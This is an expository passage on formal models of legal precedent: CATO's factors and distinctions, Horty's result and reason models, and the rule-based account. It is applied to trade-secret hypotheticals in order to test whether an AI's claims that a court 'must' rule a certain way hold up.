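An AI can argue from invented cases in the same way as long as it labels them as invented. No court has decided a hypothetical, so it can't support a statement about what courts have held. A careful hypothetical changes one fact at a time. If an AI removes both the agreement and the security measures, the example can't show that the agreement was decisive.

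### Factors, and the exact meaning of a distinction

CATO replaced dimensions with factors. Each factor is either present or absent and always favours the same side. Of the 26 factors, 13 favour the plaintiff and 13 the defendant. Some concern how carefully the plaintiff guarded the information, such as F6, F10 and F19 (the plaintiff adopted no security measures). Others concern dealings between the parties, such as F1 and F4, or how the defendant got the information, such as F2 (bribing an employee), F17 (independent development) and F26 (deception). Others concern the information itself, such as whether it saved the defendant time or money (F8) or was available from public sources (F24). Aleven and Ashley's collection grew to 148 cases.

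Factors make cases easy to compare, but they don't record degree. F10 applies whether the plaintiff disclosed its secret to one outsider or a thousand. F6 covers nearly the whole range of security measures that HYPO divided into eight positions. If the earlier plaintiff in the running example had kept its plans in a vault and the plaintiff in Case A kept them in a desk drawer that it sometimes locked, HYPO could distinguish the two cases on that dimension. CATO would give both plaintiffs F6 and find no difference. The person who assigns the factors decides beforehand how much security is enough, so that decision is not part of the argument.

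With cases reduced to sets of factors, a distinction has an exact definition. Zhang, Gray and colleagues (2026), in *Thinking Longer, Not Always Smarter*, state it in two parts. A factor is a distinction if it favours the side that won the precedent and the new case lacks it, or if it favours the side that lost the precedent and only the new case has it. Write *P* for the precedent's factors and *N* for the new case's, with the subscript *w* for those that favour the precedent's winner and *l* for those that favour its loser. The set of distinctions is then

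(*P*<sub>w</sub> − *N*<sub>w</sub>) ∪ (*N*<sub>l</sub> − *P*<sub>l</sub>),

where the minus sign removes from the first set everything that is also in the second. All other differences make the new case stronger for the side that won before.

| | Favours the precedent's winner | Favours the precedent's loser |
|---|---|---|
| In both cases | Similarity (F4 in all three cases) | Similarity: the winner won despite it (F1) |
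| Only in the precedent | **Distinction** (F6 in Case B) | Strengthens the new case |
| Only in the new case | Strengthens the new case (F21 in Cases A and B) | **Distinction** (F16 in Case C) |

It's easy to confuse which side a difference between cases helps. One passage in Bench-Capon's survey makes this mistake, treating factors that favour the defendant and appear only in the new case as strengths for the plaintiff.

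Case A has no distinctions at all. Case B has one, the missing F6, and Case C has one, the added F16.

Whether a factor is a distinction also depends on who won the precedent. In Zhang and colleagues' worked example, an earlier plaintiff lost because it had no security measures. The new plaintiff also has none and has waived confidentiality (F23), but the new defendant knew that the information was confidential (F21). F21 is a distinction here because it favours the side that lost the precedent. In Case A, the same factor only strengthened the plaintiff's argument. The waiver is also new, but it favours the side that won the precedent, so it is not a reason to depart from that decision.

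An AI that distinguishes a case should therefore point to a factor in one of the two bold cells. The defendant's lawyer in Case A could truthfully write that the earlier court made no finding about what the defendant knew, whereas here the defendant knew the information was confidential. But that difference hurts her client. An AI that relies on a precedent must instead acknowledge every distinction. Once the factors are known, a program can list the distinctions with two subtractions, so an omission is easy to detect.

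### The hierarchy above the factors

Some distinctions matter more than others. A plaintiff who lacks one kind of protection may have another that served the same purpose. To capture this, CATO placed its factors at the bottom of a hierarchy. Zhang and colleagues list 11 intermediate concerns above them, and five legal issues at the top:

- whether the information was a trade secret
- whether the defendant used it
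- whether the defendant obtained it by improper means
- whether the parties had a confidential relationship
- whether the defendant had ownership rights in the information

A link in the hierarchy means that one item is evidence for or against the item above it. For example, F1 suggests that the plaintiff did not try very hard to keep the information from the defendant. This is evidence against the broader claim that the plaintiff made reasonable efforts to maintain secrecy, which in turn bears on whether the information was a trade secret.

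Links can be strong or weak, and a path from a factor to a concern is weak if any link in it is weak. Support along a weak path fails if the same case contains an opposing factor with a strong path to the same concern. Zhang and colleagues call this blocking, and they call support that isn't blocked effective. Some conflicts are easy to resolve, such as when a waiver of confidentiality cancels an earlier promise not to disclose. Others are harder, such as Bench-Capon's example of a defendant who deceived the plaintiff but also reverse-engineered the product. There may be no general answer to whether that defendant used questionable means.

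CATO used the hierarchy to argue about how much a distinction matters. A lawyer emphasises a distinction by naming a concern that the distinguishing factor supports and pointing out that nothing in the other case supports that concern. Her opponent downplays the distinction by finding a different factor in the other case that supports the same concern for the same side. Zhang and colleagues call a distinction significant if a lawyer can emphasise it and her opponent cannot downplay it.

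CATO could also downplay a distinction by showing that it had no practical effect in the case where it was present. If the earlier company had locked away its plans but then signed a waiver of confidentiality, a later plaintiff without locks could argue that the earlier company's efforts had been ineffective anyway. Ashley and Aleven (1997) explained in *Reasoning Symbolically About Partially Matched Cases* that the program also chose how abstractly to describe a difference and blocked interpretations that other factors strongly contradicted.

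### Does the agreement make up for the missing security?

In Case B, the defendant points to the missing F6. Security measures are evidence that a plaintiff tried to maintain secrecy, but so is a nondisclosure agreement, and CATO's hierarchy links F4 to that concern as well. The plaintiff can therefore use F4 to downplay the missing F6, arguing that it too tried to keep the process secret, by making the defendant sign the agreement.

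Case B also contains F1, which counts against the plaintiff on the same concern. F1 would cancel the agreement's support if the path from F4 were weak and the path from F1 were strong. That seems unlikely, because a signed promise from the defendant is about as direct as this kind of evidence gets.

The defendant can still reasonably respond by arguing at a lower level of the hierarchy. CATO treats efforts to keep a secret from the defendant and efforts to keep it from outsiders as separate concerns. An agreement with one firm does not stop a visitor from photographing the plans. Zhang and colleagues mention general security measures in describing the outsider concern. If F6 supports that concern, the defendant can emphasise the distinction there while the plaintiff downplays it one level up. The distinction is then not significant under the definition, because the plaintiff has at least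 one way to downplay it.

This result is a little generous to the plaintiff in Case B, whose only source of support is the agreement. The earlier plaintiff had both the agreement and the security measures. CATO tests only whether any effective support remains, but a judge might well consider how much remains.

CATO also treats the absence of F6 differently from the presence of F19. Case B's plaintiff locked nothing away, but it obtained an agreement, and no court has found that it took no precautions. If a court made that finding, F19 would be a second distinction, and probably a harder one to answer.

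### Does anything make up for reverse engineering?

In Case C the distinguishing factor, F16, is in the new case, so the plaintiff has to search the precedent for something comparable. F16 suggests that outsiders could have obtained the information legitimately. The precedent's only factor for the defendant, F1, is about what the plaintiff told the defendant and doesn't suggest that anyone else could have worked out the process. The defendant can emphasise that the earlier court never had to consider this question. The plaintiff cannot downplay the distinction at this level, so it is significant.

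The answer may change if the plaintiff is allowed to argue at a more abstract level. Both F1 and F16 bear on whether the information was a trade secret, so the plaintiff could say that each defendant had an argument on that issue and the earlier one lost anyway. Zhang and colleagues allow comparisons at any level up to the legal issues. In one of their examples, invasive techniques (F22) in one case offset identical products (F18) in the other, because both support a finding of improper means. Under that rule, the plaintiff in Case C could downplay F16 too, unless the agreement or the security measures block F1. CATO was stricter and generally looked for parallels at the concerns directly above the factors, because a very broad parallel is unconvincing.

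So the same distinction in the same case can be significant or not, depending on how far up the hierarchy a lawyer may go. A checker would have to set that limit in advance. Otherwise an AI could explain away almost any distinction by describing both cases in vague enough terms.

Even with a fixed limit, saying "the cases are similar in substance" should not count as downplaying a distinction. An AI that downplays a distinction should name the concern it relies on and the factor that replaces the missing one. In Case B it could do both. In Case C it should admit that reverse engineering is a significant distinction and answer it another way, ideally by citing a case that a plaintiff won even though others could have reverse-engineered the product.

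### Rules, predictions and values

Rissland's group at Amherst built CABARET, which combined cases with rules to analyze the tax deduction for a home office. A statute sets the conditions for the deduction, but the rules don't settle what the statute's terms mean, so CABARET used past cases to interpret them. This reduced irrelevant distinctions, because a difference between two cases mattered only if it concerned a term in dispute. An AI argument should meet the same standard. If the defendant in Case C accepted that the process was a trade secret, and disputed only whether it had promised to keep the process confidential, reverse engineering would be irrelevant.

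Stefanie Brüninghaus and Ashley built Issue-Based Prediction (IBP) to predict which side would win. It joined CATO's separate issues into one logical structure, in which the plaintiff has to show both that the information was a trade secret and that it was misappropriated. Information counts as a trade secret if it was valuable and the plaintiff tried to keep it secret. Misappropriation requires either improper means or use of the information in breach of a confidential relationship. IBP worked out which side the factors and past cases favoured on each issue, then combined the results.

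IBP also allowed for differences in the strength of factors. It classed a factor as weak if knowing that it applied raised the favoured side's chance of winning by less than 20% over the baseline, and it disregarded an issue that only weak factors raised. In Case C, F16 is the only factor that IBP assigns to the issue of whether the information was valuable. If F16 turned out to be weak, IBP would disregard that issue, and with it the distinction that CATO treats as significant.

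The accuracy figures are now mostly of historical interest. *A Methodology for Designing Systems to Reason with Legal Cases* (2016) reports that IBP predicted 170 of 186 trade-secret cases correctly, or 91.4%. A version of HYPO predicted only 68.3% correctly, mainly because it gave no answer in 50 cases, and it was right in 93% of the cases it did answer. All of these programs started from factors that people had assigned by hand.

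The 2016 work also offered a way to turn CATO's hierarchy into a program that decides cases. In Bench-Capon's results, the version based directly on CATO got 25 of 32 outcomes right, and the best refined versions got 31. The method improves a program by comparing its answers with the real outcomes and then going back to the decisions, so the higher figure is better evidence of how well the program fits known cases than of how it would do on new ones.

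Other researchers asked why a court should prefer one set of factors to another when no precedent has compared them. Such gaps are unavoidable because, with 13 factors on each side, each party has 2<sup>13</sup> = 8,192 possible combinations, which makes about 67 million possible pairings between the two parties. Bench-Capon remarks that settling them all would probably take more cases than courts have ever decided, even after allowing for overlaps.

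A 1993 critique of HYPO by Donald Berman and Carole Hafner led to programs that explained such preferences by the purposes, or values, that the law serves. Trevor Bench-Capon and Giovanni Sartor formalised the idea in 2003, and Matthias Grabmair later built a value-based system called VJAP. In Case C, the plaintiff might use this approach to argue that the precedent protects people who rely on promises of confidentiality, and that the promise matters just as much when others could study the product. The defendant might argue that the law gives no lasting protection to what a competitor could discover honestly. An AI that argues this way should show where a court endorsed the value and ranked it above the competing one, because the precedent gives no authority to a ranking the AI made itself.

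### Arguments for either side

HYPO and CATO would write a competent argument for either party. In Case C they would give the plaintiff a close precedent and the defendant a significant distinction, without deciding who should win. Ashley designed HYPO this way because he thought legal disputes rarely have a single right answer, so the program's job was to find the best arguments and rank the cases behind them. Even IBP predicts only how a court is likely to rule, and a court that is likely to rule for the plaintiff may still be free not to.

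The gap is clearest in Case A. CATO finds no distinctions there and one additional strength, so the defendant has no good reply to the precedent. Even so, the program contains no rule that the court must then decide for the plaintiff. The plaintiff's lawyer claimed in all three cases that the court *must* rule for her client. HYPO and CATO can supply her opponent's replies, but they can't determine whether her claim is true.

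## When a precedent forces an outcome

To test a claim that a court *must* decide a certain way, a checker needs a rule for when a precedent leaves the court no choice. John Horty, a philosopher at the University of Maryland, published two such rules in 2011, called the result model and the reason model. Legal theorists had already argued about the ideas behind them, but Horty stated them in terms of factors, precisely enough to prove things about them. The two models give the same answer for Cases A and C but different answers for Case B.

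### The result model

Suppose a plaintiff won an earlier case, and a new plaintiff's case has all the same strengths and no additional weaknesses. If the first plaintiff deserved to win, so does the second. Lawyers call this reasoning *a fortiori* ("with stronger reason"), and under the result model a precedent binds only in this way.

In the notation used for distinctions, where *P* is the precedent, *N* the new case, and *w* and *l* mark the factors for the precedent's winner and loser, the precedent forces the new case for the same side exactly when

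*P*<sub>w</sub> ⊆ *N*<sub>w</sub> and *N*<sub>l</sub> ⊆ *P*<sub>l</sub>,

where ⊆ means that everything in the set on the left is also in the set on the right. In words, the new case must have every factor that favoured the earlier winner, and no factor for the other side that the precedent lacked. This is the same as requiring that the set of distinctions defined for CATO be empty.

In Case A, the plaintiff has both of the earlier plaintiff's factors, F4 and F6, and the defendant has only F1, which the earlier defendant also had, so the plaintiff must win. In Case B, the plaintiff does not have F6, so the precedent does not force an outcome. In Case C, the defendant has F16, which the earlier defendant lacked, so the court is again free to decide either way.

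The result model uses only a case's factors and outcome, not the court's opinion. Oddly, this means that the more a court finds in the winner's favour, the fewer later cases its decision controls. For example, if the earlier court had also found, even in passing, that the plaintiff's product was unique on the market (F15), the precedent would no longer force the outcome in Case A, because the plaintiff in Case A has no such finding in its favour.

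### The reason model

The earlier court ruled for the plaintiff because of the nondisclosure agreement, despite the disclosure in negotiations. A lawyer could fairly infer that, for that court, the agreement outweighs the disclosure.

The reason model builds on this inference. The legal philosopher Grant Lamond proposed the underlying idea in 2005, Horty formalised it in 2011, and Horty and Bench-Capon developed the factor-based version in 2012. Horty (2025) gives a book-length account in which the common law grows as courts jointly build a priority ordering among reasons.

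Write *R* for the court's stated reason, which is some or all of the winner's factors. Let *X* be any set of factors favouring the side that won the precedent, and *Y* any set favouring the side that lost. The decision ranks *Y* below *X*, written *Y* < *X*, whenever

*R* ⊆ *X* and *Y* ⊆ *P*<sub>l</sub>.

So the decision ranks the stated reason above all the opposing factors in the case, taken together. It also ranks any set of factors for the winner that includes the stated reason above any subset of those opposing factors, since adding factors for the winner or removing factors for the loser can only strengthen the winner's case. It does not rank anything above factors that were absent, because the court never had to weigh them.

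A case base is consistent if its decisions never rank *X* above *Y* and also *Y* above *X*. A court facing a new case may choose any outcome, and any reason for it, that keeps the case base consistent. If only one side can win without creating a contradiction, the case base forces a decision for that side.

The precedent in the running example has the reason {F4} and the losing factor F1, so it establishes

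{F1} < {F4}.

In Case A, a court that ruled for the defendant would have to give F1 as its reason, because no other factor favors the defendant. That ruling would rank F1 above all of the plaintiff's factors together, and therefore above F4 alone. The precedent ranks F4 above F1, so the plaintiff must win.

The precedent also forces a ruling for the plaintiff in Case B. The defendant again has only F1, and a ruling for the defendant would rank {F1} above {F4, F21} and so above {F4}, which contradicts the precedent. The missing security measures make no difference, because the earlier court didn't rely on them. The plaintiff would have to win even if F21, the defendant's knowledge that the information was confidential, were absent.

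In Case C, the defendant can rely on F16. A court could rule for the defendant because the process was open to reverse engineering, which would establish {F16} < {F4, F6} with the sides reversed, that is,

{F4, F6} < {F16}.

A court could rule for the defendant without contradicting the precedent, because reverse engineering was not among the factors that the agreement outweighed. It could also rule for the plaintiff, so the precedent does not force either outcome.

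But the court can rule for the defendant in Case C only if its reason includes F16, with or without F1. Ruling for the defendant because of F1 alone would rank F1 above F4, which the precedent rules out.

The court in Case C can rule for either side, but its decision will bind later courts. Suppose the only factor for the plaintiff in Case D is an agreement (F4), and the only factor for the defendant is reverse engineering (F16). The original precedent doesn't decide Case D. If the court in Case C ruled for the plaintiff because of the agreement, its decision ranks F4 above F1 and F16 together, so the plaintiff in Case D must win. If it ruled for the defendant because of F16, the defendant in Case D must win.

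### A test with two subtractions

Applying the definition of the reason model directly could be slow. To show that the plaintiff must win, a program would have to take every reason a court might give for ruling for the defendant and compare it with every precedent. With five defendant factors, there are 31 possible reasons.

Prakken (2021), in *A Formal Analysis of some Factor- and Precedent-based Accounts of Precedential Constraint*, proved that a much simpler test gives the same answer when the case base is consistent. For each precedent won by the side in question, compute

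(*R* − *N*<sub>w</sub>) ∪ (*N*<sub>l</sub> − *P*<sub>l</sub>).

The relevant differences between a precedent and a new case are the parts of the court's reason that the new case lacks and the opposing factors that only the new case has. The case base forces the outcome if and only if at least one precedent has no relevant differences from the new case.

The test works because a court's strongest reason for departing from a precedent combines every opposing factor in the new case. If that reason contains only factors the earlier court found insufficient, no smaller set of them could succeed.

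| | Reason factors missing from the new case | New factors for the defendant | Forced for the plaintiff? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Case A | None | None | Yes |
| Case B | None | None | Yes |
| Case C | None | F16 | No |

The formula is CATO's list of distinctions with *R* in place of *P*<sub>w</sub>. If the court's reason includes every factor that favoured the winner, *R* and *P*<sub>w</sub> are the same set, and the test becomes the result model's test. If the earlier court had said that the plaintiff won because of the agreement *and* the security measures, Case B would be open in both models.

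When it is unclear which factors a court relied on, a cautious checker can treat all the factors favoring the winner as the court's reason. It will miss some outcomes that the precedent forces, but it won't report an outcome as forced merely because someone left out factors the court relied on.

In one of Prakken's examples, two precedents favour opposite sides. In both cases, the information was available elsewhere and the plaintiff had disclosed it to outsiders, which favoured the defendant. The plaintiff won the first case, in which the defendant had deceived the plaintiff and the plaintiff had taken security measures. The defendant won the second, in which the only factor for the plaintiff was that the defendant had bribed an employee.

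The new case involves a bribe, security measures, disclosure to outsiders and a product that someone could reverse-engineer. Under the result model, neither precedent forces the outcome, so the court can rule for either side. The plaintiff's precedent involved deception, which is missing here, and didn't involve a product that could be reverse-engineered. The defendant's precedent didn't involve security measures, and it included a finding that the information was available elsewhere, which nobody has made in the new case.

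Counting the relevant differences does not break this tie, because each precedent has two. Prakken also proved that when neither precedent forces the outcome, the differences from one are never a subset of the differences from the other. A lawyer therefore cannot show that her precedent is closer by showing that it has only some of the differences her opponent's has. Either side may still argue that its precedent's differences matter less, but it must base that argument on something beyond the two lists of differences.

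### Following a rule or narrowing it

Judges and lawyers usually talk about precedents as sources of rules. They might say that an earlier case stands for the rule "if the defendant signed a nondisclosure agreement, the plaintiff wins". A later court must then either apply the rule or narrow it by adding an exception.

If courts could narrow rules however they liked, the rules wouldn't bind anyone. The legal philosopher Joseph Raz, drawing on work by A. W. B. Simpson, therefore set two conditions on narrowing a rule. A later court may change the rule only by adding restrictions, and the restricted rule must still produce the same outcome in the case that introduced the original rule and in any later case that relied on it.

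In Case C, a court could narrow the rule to "if the defendant signed a nondisclosure agreement, the plaintiff wins, *unless the information could be reverse-engineered*". This meets both conditions. The new rule covers fewer cases than the old one, and the earlier plaintiff still wins under it, because nobody had found that its process could be reverse-engineered. The court could not add the exception "unless the plaintiff disclosed the information in negotiations", because then the earlier plaintiff would have lost.

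The reason model gave these same answers. Horty proved that the two accounts always allow the same decisions. He presents this result in *Constraint and Freedom in the Common Law* (2015) and argues from it that courts are better understood as ranking reasons than as making and amending rules.

The core of the proof is short. In Horty's formal version, the exception that a later court adds to an old rule is always that court's own reason for ruling the other way. Call this reason *V*. A later court that rules against the side that won the precedent runs into trouble only if two things are both true:

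- *R* ⊆ *N*<sub>w</sub>. The old court's reason is present in the new case. The old rule therefore applies, and the later court has to add the exception "unless *V*".
- *V* ⊆ *P*<sub>l</sub>. The new court's reason was already present in the old case. The exception would therefore have changed the old outcome, which Raz's second condition forbids.

The same decision can be described in terms of priorities. The old decision ranks *R* above *V* if *V* was among the losing factors (the second item on the list). The new decision ranks *V* above *R* if *R* is among the factors it overrides (the first item). So the rankings contradict each other exactly when the old rule can't be narrowed.

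In Case B, Horty's restriction on exceptions stops a judge from ruling for the defendant by narrowing the old rule to "if the defendant signed an agreement *and the plaintiff took security measures*, the plaintiff wins". Raz's two conditions, read loosely, allow this change, since the new rule is narrower and the earlier plaintiff, who locked up its plans, still wins under it. Horty also requires an exception to be a reason in the defendant's favour, and the absence of security measures (F6) isn't one.

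If the court in Case B found that the plaintiff had taken no security measures at all, F19 would apply, which favours the defendant. The court could then rule for the defendant because of F19 without contradicting the precedent, so Case B would be open. Bench-Capon and Atkinson (2021) point out in *Precedential Constraint* that many of CATO's cases have neither F6 nor F19. A checker that treated every missing F6 as an F19 would report that courts are free in many cases where they are bound under the reason model.

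Because of the equivalence, the same test can check an AI's argument whether it is worded as "the agreement outweighs the disclosure" or as "the rule in the earlier case applies and no exception is available".

### Required, permitted and barred

Both models sort the possible outcomes of a new case into three groups. An outcome is *required* if the case base forces it, *barred* if the case base forces the opposite outcome, and *permitted* if the court could rule either way.

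The table applies these labels to the three cases. It also includes the dispute from the discussion of citation checks, in which the defendant never signed an agreement. That dispute has factors F6 and F21 for the plaintiff and F1 for the defendant.

| Outcome | Result model | Reason model |
|---|---|---|
| Case A: plaintiff wins | Required | Required |
| Case A: defendant wins | Barred | Barred |
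| Case B: plaintiff wins | Permitted | Required |
| Case B: defendant wins | Permitted | Barred |
| Case C: plaintiff wins | Permitted | Permitted |
| Case C: defendant wins | Permitted | Permitted |
| No agreement: plaintiff wins | Permitted | Permitted |
| No agreement: defendant wins | Permitted | Permitted |

The plaintiff's lawyer wrote in all three cases that the court *must* rule for her client. She is right about Case A and wrong about Case C. For Case B, the answer depends on which model of precedent is used.

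The defence lawyer in the case without an agreement also wrote that her client "must" win. Citation checks could not distinguish her argument from the plaintiff's in Case A. Both formal models do, because the precedent requires the plaintiff to win Case A but only permits her client to win.

She could correct her argument by changing "must" to "may", because a court *may* reach any outcome that isn't barred, while "must" is true only of required outcomes. None of the three labels covers the intermediate claim that a precedent *supports* one side. In Case C, the precedent supports the plaintiff because the plaintiff won it and it shares three factors with the new case, but the label is the same as for an outcome with no support. A checker still needs CATO's comparison of similarities and distinctions to assess a claim of support.

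A permitted outcome can also be a poor one, because "permitted" means only that the ruling wouldn't contradict an earlier decision. Suppose a defendant bribed one of the plaintiff's employees (F2) and lied to obtain the secret (F26), and its only defence is that the plaintiff disclosed some of the information in negotiations (F1). If the running precedent is the only one in the case base, both models permit a ruling for this defendant. This case involves no agreement, and the models contain no information about whether deception is worse than breaking a promise.

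In the reason model, the labels apply to reasons as well as outcomes. For example, an AI might argue that the defendant in Case C can win because the plaintiff disclosed the process in negotiations. The precedent permits that outcome but bars the reason, because the earlier court decided that an agreement outweighs that kind of disclosure. A checker that compared only outcomes would miss the error, and so would the result model, because it doesn't represent reasons.

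A court with the power to overrule a precedent can still reach an outcome that the precedent bars. Ruling for the defendant in Case B reverses the precedent's ranking on the reason model, which amounts to overruling it, while ruling for the defendant in Case C distinguishes the precedent and leaves its ranking intact. A brief to a court that can overrule may therefore ask for a barred outcome if it openly asks the court to overrule the precedent.

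### When the precedents contradict each other

Both models work best with a consistent case base, and real courts don't always supply one. Di Florio, Dong and Rotolo (2025), in *A Modal Logic for Temporal and Jurisdictional Classifier Models*, give a small example from trade secret law:

| | For the plaintiff | For the defendant | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Earlier case 1 | Security measures | Reverse-engineerable, disclosed to outsiders | Plaintiff won |
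| Earlier case 2 | Security measures, deception | Reverse-engineerable | Defendant won |
| New case | Security measures, deception | Reverse-engineerable, disclosed to outsiders | Undecided |

The plaintiff in the second case had a stronger position than the plaintiff in the first but still lost. In the new case, the result model forces both outcomes. The plaintiff must win because it has everything the first plaintiff had plus the deception, and the defendant must win because it has everything the second defendant had plus the disclosure.

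In the result model, a contradiction between two precedents affects only new cases that both precedents cover. In the reason model as defined above, a single contradiction anywhere in the case base forces the outcome for both sides in every new case, because the case base stays inconsistent whatever decision a court adds. Horty has sketched a repair that requires a later court only to avoid adding new contradictions. Until a checker includes something like this repair, it should look for contradictions before it labels any case.

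Lawyers already have ways to resolve many of these conflicts. Di Florio and colleagues build two of them, the rank of the court and the date of the decision, into a logic. In their example, based on the civil courts of England and Wales, six earlier decisions are relevant to a new case in the High Court, and they disagree. Two come from County Courts, which don't bind the High Court. A third is a Supreme Court decision that the court later overruled. The remaining three still disagree, and the principle for resolving such conflicts favours the more recent decision of the higher court. The work is theoretical, so it doesn't show how many conflicts this would resolve in an actual body of case law.

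Contradictions can be very common in data that doesn't come from reasoned decisions. *A Fortiori Case-Based Reasoning* (van Woerkom, Grossi and colleagues, 2024) presents software that applies the result model to datasets, treating each row as a decided case. One dataset covered 5,873 people who had been arrested and scored by COMPAS, a commercial program that assesses the risk of reoffending. The outcome of each case was whether the person reoffended within two years. Only 473 of the cases, or 8%, were consistent with the rest.

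A few unusual cases caused most of the problems. In one, a 23-year-old man charged with a felony, with 11 earlier offences, did not reoffend. The result model then implies that nobody with a less worrying record should reoffend either, so his case alone forces the outcome of 4,036 cases. In an opposite case, a 49-year-old woman charged with a misdemeanour, with no earlier offences, did reoffend.

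The data record whether people reoffended, so the 92% inconsistency doesn't apply to court precedents. Nobody who commits a crime is trying to be consistent with what earlier people did. To test this explanation, van Woerkom and colleagues reduced the data to age and number of earlier offences and relabelled each person with a simple rule for predicting risk. The relabelled cases were fully consistent. A low consistency score can therefore show that the outcomes didn't come from the kind of reasoning the model describes. For a checker, it could equally mean that someone recorded the wrong factors or left out the one that explains why two similar cases had different outcomes.

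### How often precedents settle a case

A single precedent forces the outcome in few of the possible cases. The running example uses five factors, which can be present or absent in 32 combinations. The precedent forces a decision for the plaintiff in 4 of these under the result model and 8 under the reason model. With all 26 of CATO's factors, it forces a decision in one of every 16,384 combinations under the result model and one of every 8,192 under the reason model.

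In the reason model, each extra factor in the court's reason halves the number of factor combinations for which a precedent forces the outcome, and each extra factor on the losing side doubles it. A precedent is therefore most powerful when one side won for a simple reason despite many factors against it. These counts make precedents look weaker than they are in practice, because real disputes aren't spread evenly over the combinations. Most involve only a handful of factors, and the same ones recur.

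Van Woerkom and colleagues call a case base *complete* if it forces an outcome in every possible situation. One of their datasets, based on the Dutch law of civil wrongs, is complete, but only because it contains an entry for each of the 1,024 possible situations. They generated the outcomes from a formula, so the dataset can't be used to measure how much of the law real judgments have settled.

Bench-Capon and Atkinson come closer to a realistic test. They took six real trade-secret cases, all won by the plaintiff, and went through them in order, asking whether the earlier cases forced the outcome of the next. They did this first with the ordinary reason model, then with a version that, like IBP, treats each legal issue separately.

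| Case | For the plaintiff | For the defendant | Ordinary reason model | Issue by issue |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *National Instruments* | F18, F21 | F1 | No earlier case | No earlier case |
| *Bryce* | F4, F6, F18, F21 | F1 | Forced | Forced |
| *K & G* | F6, F14, F15, F18, F21 | F16, F25 | Open | Open |
| *Televation* | F6, F12, F15, F18, F21 | F10, F16 | Open | Open |
| *Mason* | F6, F15, F21 | F1, F16 | Open | Forced |
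| *Boeing* | F4, F6, F12, F14, F21 | F1, F10 | Open | Forced |

The ordinary reason model forces the outcome in one of the five cases that had predecessors. *Bryce* follows from *National Instruments*, in which the court held that the defendant's knowledge that the information was confidential (F21) outweighed the disclosure in negotiations (F1). The result model would also force only *Bryce*, so including the courts' reasons forces no additional outcomes in this series.

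Comparing issues separately changes the result in *Mason*. The defendant had two points in its favour, the disclosure in negotiations and the possibility of reverse engineering. Earlier courts had each rejected one of them, but none had rejected both together, so the ordinary model leaves the case open. When the issues are separate, *K & G* settles whether the information was valuable, because there the uniqueness of the product (F15) outweighed reverse engineering (F16). *National Instruments* settles whether there was a confidential relationship, and the two precedents together force the outcome.

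Six cases are too few to support a general rate, and Bench-Capon and Atkinson arranged them to suit the illustration rather than in the order the courts decided them. The courts were in six different states, so none of the decisions bound the court in any of the other cases. Because the plaintiff won every case, the series couldn't show whether either method would sometimes force the wrong outcome.

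Bench-Capon and Atkinson also cite a larger comparison. The issue-based program IBP reached a prediction in 99.5% of cases, and a program that compared whole cases did so in 73.1%. The second figure matches the version of HYPO described earlier. Both figures are rates of prediction, not of forced outcomes, but they suggest that whole-case comparison often leaves undecided a case that issue-by-issue comparison would decide.

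How often precedent binds also depends on how abstractly the cases are described. In *The Role of Intermediate Factors in Explaining Precedential Constraint*, Bench-Capon reports Canavotto and Horty's finding that some cases are forced when the model uses the broader concerns in CATO's hierarchy but open when it uses only the basic factors, while other cases are the reverse. Case B can illustrate the first kind. If the cases were described only as ones where the plaintiff had made efforts to keep its process secret, with no mention of the agreement or the locked plans, the comparison would no longer include the missing F6, and even the result model would require the plaintiff to win. Bench-Capon concludes that the broader concerns should help explain a decision but should not be used to determine whether a precedent forces it.

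## Disputes over what a precedent binds later courts to

The plaintiff's lawyer was wrong about Case C only if a court may decline to apply an earlier court's rule when the new case has an extra fact that weighs against applying it. Both of Horty's models assume that courts may do this. Some legal philosophers think courts may not, and on their account she was right in all three cases.

### Precedents as rules

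The best-known defenders of this stricter view are two American law professors, Larry Alexander and Emily Sherwin. Alexander and Sherwin (2004), in *Judges as Rulemakers*, argue that a precedent works much like a small piece of legislation. Their account has four steps:

1. A court that settles a disputed question of law lays down a rule for cases of that kind.
2. The rule binds later courts in every case it covers, including cases where applying it seems wrong.
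3. A later court therefore has two choices. It can apply the rule or, if it has the power, overrule it.
4. A court that "distinguishes" a case the rule covers has added an exception to the rule. It has therefore overruled the precedent in part, whatever it calls the move.

In the running example, the rule is "if the defendant signed a nondisclosure agreement, the plaintiff wins". The defendants in Cases A, B and C all signed one, so the plaintiff must win all three. The reverse engineering in Case C might be a good reason to change the rule, but only a court with the power to overrule could do so.

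As Bix summarises it, the argument for this account starts from the claim that judges working with precedents can reason in only two ways, by deducing an answer from a definite rule or by reasoning freely about morality and facts. If a judge may make an exception whenever a difference between two cases seems important enough, the precedent doesn't constrain her. Alexander (2011), in *Precedential Constraint, its Scope and Strength*, compares three models of precedent and finds that only the rule model is both constraining and coherent.

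The reason model looks like a counterexample to the rule account. Under the reason model, the court in Case C may rule for the defendant because of reverse engineering (F16), but not because of the disclosure in negotiations (F1) alone. The court is partly free and partly bound, and it has not deduced its decision from a rule. A defender of the rule account can reply that this works only because someone has already listed the factors and decided which side each one favours. A judge has no such list, and may have to reason quite freely to decide that reverse engineering matters at all. This is a fair point about courts, but it has less force against a checker, which works from a fixed list.

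The rule account has more trouble with what courts do. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, even when a judge states a holding, later courts don't treat its exact wording as binding. This makes a holding unlike a statute, although the contrast is easy to exaggerate, since lawyers have to interpret statutes too. Distinguishing is a bigger problem, because lower courts routinely distinguish the decisions of higher courts without being accused of overruling them. Lawyers also see overruling as a change in the law, which normally applies to past events as well as future ones, but they don't usually think that distinguishing a decision changes the law.

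Alexander and Sherwin are recommending a practice as well as describing one, so they can answer that courts ought to distinguish precedents less. They accept that their model's main drawback is its apparent resistance to change. *Los jueces como creadores de reglas*, a Spanish version of their argument, also limits the model to precedents from the same court or one of equal rank. The strict rule is easier to accept there because a court can often overrule such precedents, whereas a trial judge cannot overrule the decisions of a higher court.

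### Precedents as decisions on particular facts

*Do Precedents Create Rules?* (Lamond 2005) bases its account of precedent on distinguishing, the practice of declining to follow a precedent because of a new fact. If any court may do this, the earlier court cannot have settled what should happen when that fact is present. It decided only how the reasons balanced in the case before it. Later courts must treat that decision as correct, even if they would have weighed the reasons differently.

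The earlier court never weighed reverse engineering, so on this view its decision left the question open, and the court in Case C would not be making an exception.

Horty's equivalence proof narrows the dispute. An account that lets later courts narrow rules under Raz's two conditions gives a checker the same verdicts as the reason model, so what matters is whether a court without the power to overrule may add an exception at all. (McBride (2018), in *No Reasons*, also argues that Lamond misdescribes Raz's account in important ways.)

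The table adds the strict rule to the verdicts of Horty's two models.

| | Strict rule | Reason model | Result model |
|---|---|---|---|
| What binds later courts | "If F4, the plaintiff wins" | F4 outweighs F1 | The outcome, in cases at least as strong |
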